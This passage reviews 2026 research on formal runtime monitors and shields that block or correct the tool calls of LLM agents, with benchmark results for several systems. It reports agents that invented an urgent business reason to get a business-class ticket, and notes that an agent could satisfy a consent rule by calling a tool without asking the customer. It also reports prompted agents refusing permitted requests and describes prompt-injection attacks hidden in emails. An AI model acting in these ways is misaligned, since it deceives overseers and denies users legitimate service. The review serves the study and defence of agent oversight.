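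| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Kamath and colleagues report that average success rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Weighting the domains in the table by their number of tasks gives lower averages, 66.1 to 69.3 per cent for Claude and 61.0 to 64.3 per cent for GPT-5, but success still rises by about three points. A run counts as successful only if the agent also followed the rules, so success can rise when Agent-C rejects a forbidden call and the model gets another chance to do the task properly.

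Open-weight models gained far more. The table compares Agent-C with DynaGuard and with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules when the agent proposes certain actions. The conformance figures are averages over three Qwen3 models and all tasks, and the success figures are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

| Safeguard | Average conformance | Success, shop | Success, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
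| None | 37.8% | 25.5% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues configured the rival safeguards themselves, so the comparison may understate how well those safeguards work. Enforcement also slowed the agent. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without a safeguard.

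Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025. Newer models may have very different conformance rates without enforcement, but the theorem applies to any model.

### Why withholding a call is enough

The shield on the icy grid has to act early because the agent may slide. A tool call, however, has no effect until the software sends it, so if Agent-C withholds the call that opens an order, the order stays closed. An agent can always obey a "before" rule by making no more calls, so a program can enforce the rule by checking only the pending call, without modeling physical dynamics.

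*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives conditions under which this kind of blocking provably works. Every effect must pass through the checkpoint. The checkpoint must reject every unsafe call, and a rejection or a technical failure must stop the call. The system must also check and carry out calls one at a time, because if two run at once, one may change the facts on which the other's approval depended.

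Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. Suppose an agent requests a refund without approval and the program blocks the request. If the monitor records the attempt as a violation, it stays in its failure state and the program rejects every later request, including valid ones. Resetting the monitor is not always safe because, as with a shield, it can erase history needed to apply the rule. A checkpoint that lets the agent continue must check each new request against the effects that actually occurred.

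Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce. If every refund must be followed by a confirmation, a program may have to consider whether the confirmation tool could fail before allowing the refund. Agent-C's solver has to find only one continuation that satisfies the rules, and that continuation may depend on favourable tool outputs. A shield that solves a game must also account for unfavourable outputs.

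### Three systems from 2026

Later systems differ in how they obtain the formal rules and in what the agent learns after a blocked call.

| System | Source of the formal rules | Check | After a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | a person or a language model | solver, over the whole history | the model generates another call |
| VIGIL | a language model, from the documentation and the vocabulary of the run | solver, over the whole history | the operator's software halts, asks the user or rolls back |
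| ContrAgent | a language model, with human review | automaton state, updated at each call | a message that can name the missing step |
| MENTOR | several language models, once per manual | game for the order of calls, solver for their arguments | advice on a permitted next call |

None of the three newer studies compares its system with Agent-C, and each uses different tests, so the four systems cannot be ranked by their percentages.

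#### VIGIL: finding violations in recorded runs

In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study what software vendors call skills. Unlike the learned skills in the robot experiments, these are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and their documentation often contains ordering rules. In one example, an agent processing video from a car had to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it. Each call looked normal, but the agent used the estimate in the next step without checking it and validated only the final result.

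VIGIL's rules can require two calls to concern the same object, so validating one file does not allow an agent to use another. Li and colleagues applied VIGIL and three alternatives to 152 recorded runs, which they had labelled by hand. One alternative, Progent, turns rules into permissions for individual calls.

| Checker | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
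| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL found 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. The second figure depends on how common violations are, and nearly half of these runs contained one. If only one run in a hundred did, about nine in ten alarms would be false at the same error rates. In a separate study of 216 runs with published packages, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which Li and colleagues confirmed 34. One agent had run Databricks commands without first passing the version check that the documentation required.

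#### ContrAgent: the same rules for another model

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the question of reuse. Its system, ContrAgent, expresses contracts in LTL over finite traces. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, the guarantee "refund only after a policy check" is written ¬refund W check. ContrAgent uses progression, so the computation needed to check a contract does not grow with the length of the history.

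ContrAgent was tested on SOPBench, which covers written procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The procedure permits the goal in some tasks and forbids it in others. The table gives averages for the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each area.

| Method | Permitted goals achieved | Forbidden goals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
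| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Xiao and colleagues then switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the same contracts. With the procedure in the prompt, the share of forbidden goals blocked fell from 94 to 45 per cent. With ContrAgent, it stayed at 98 per cent, but the share of permitted goals achieved fell from 90 to 68 per cent. This fits the theory that the policy affects the agent's success but not the shield's guarantee.

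The prompted agent also achieved fewer permitted goals when there were more constraints. It achieved 87 per cent on tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18 per cent on tasks with ten or more. It still blocked 84 per cent of forbidden goals, so it mostly erred by refusing permitted requests. ContrAgent achieved at least 77 per cent of permitted goals regardless of the number of constraints.

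#### MENTOR: advice as well as blocking

A blocked agent may try again. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row by the model Gemma 4, including harmless lookups. DynaGuard wrongly reported that the agent first needed the user's confirmation. In another task, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight.

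MENTOR builds one shield from a company manual and uses it for every task under that manual. It solves the same kind of game as an ordinary shield to find calls that would make a violation unavoidable, but it also marks calls that bring the agent closer to finishing. For example, a travel manual may require the agent to check the distance before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train without doing so, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the distance check for the same two cities. It also stops the agent from ending the task while a duty remains open, up to a limit on the number of calls.

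With open-weight models, MENTOR can also set the probability of unsafe tool names to zero as the model generates text. This helped Llama 3.1, a small model that often failed to act on written advice.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. On this measure, an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each independent run would pass 59 per cent of tasks. The table gives results for four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark from the same group.

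| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Shop | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. The scores combine rule compliance and task completion, so they do not show how many of the remaining failures broke a rule.

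On SOPBench's banking tasks, MENTOR's written advice raised the pass rate from 33 to 80 per cent for Gemma 4, but only from 82 to 90 per cent for the larger Qwen3.6. Better models therefore seem to need less help with such procedures. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are newer than the models in the Agent-C study but relatively small. The studies give no comparable figures for the largest current models.

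### When the logs contain no approvals

An ordering rule adds nothing if the earlier event never appears in the log. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. Each rule required an approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. One benchmark, AgentDojo, tests agents against instructions that an attacker has hidden in emails or other data.

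In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, so the rule "no deletion before approval" flagged every deletion, just as a keyword rule that looked for deletions would have. An AgentDojo user sends only one message, so the agent could not have asked for approval.

STAC, another benchmark, contains attacks built from chains of tool calls that each look harmless alone. The rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8 per cent of its 483 chains, but only 6 chains contained an approval call. Neither benchmark records when each call was made, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use these logs to test rules such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

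Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms in AgentDojo's banking tasks by replacing the general rule about payments with a rule about specific values, which flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, though there were only 25 such runs, and detection fell from 79 to 70 per cent of successful attacks. Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the more specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

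Li and colleagues also found little advantage for temporal rules on AgentDojo. VIGIL reached 94.2 per cent on a score that combines missed violations and false alarms, compared with 94.1 for the language-model judge and 91.9 for AgentSpec. They explain that most violations in that benchmark are visible in a single call.

This criticism applies less to τ-bench, where the agent and the customer talk back and forth. Kekatos and colleagues found a customer's approval before the agent changed any data in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs. They did not measure how the five rules perform on τ-bench, because it has no attack labels. All their results come from replaying logs, so the results do not show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

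### Whether the rule and the labels are right

A program can perfectly enforce a formal rule that does not match what the company meant. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives G(¬auth → ¬access) as an example of a safety rule. If "auth" means that the user is currently logged in, this formula blocks access again after the user logs out, whereas ¬access W auth blocks access only until the first login. If "auth" is the login call itself, it is true at only one step, so the formula blocks every later access.

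The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the authentication formula that Kamath and colleagues give as an illustration covers only the email lookup. On its own, this formula would lock out customers who use their name and postcode.

Language models can draft the formal rules, with mixed results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy for Agent-C, Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and success as with hand-written rules. In VIGIL, a translation turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about any calendar change, which caused a false alarm when an agent moved one appointment. MENTOR uses one model to translate the manual and another to write test runs, and revises the rules until they agree with the test runs. Anand and colleagues note that this agreement does not prove that the rules capture the manual.

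A rule may also be missing. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs and found that their contracts caught 75.1 per cent. Correcting the most influential label, which records whether the main action succeeded, raised this only to 75.4 per cent. They conclude that the contracts did not cover the remaining cases.

For other rules, the label itself may be wrong. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed" to record a customer's consent. An agent that called it without asking the customer would satisfy the formal rule without having consent. Ferrando argues more generally that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. Anand and colleagues saw agents invent an urgent business reason to get a business-class ticket. MENTOR takes the reason from the user's original request, but it relies on another language model to read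 that request and label some tool outputs. Open-weight models often did this badly unless Anand and colleagues trained them for it.

Some events do not appear in the log as separate steps. VIGIL missed a violation in one run where a single call started a script that archived a file and deleted the original. The rule required an integrity check between the two actions, but VIGIL's input showed only that call. Labels can also be wrong when the log contains every event. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an error in its own labelling program, which matched calls to results by an ID number that most τ-bench logs reuse. The program therefore paired some completed actions with the results of unrelated calls. All these systems also depend on accurate logs that neither the agent nor an attacker can alter.
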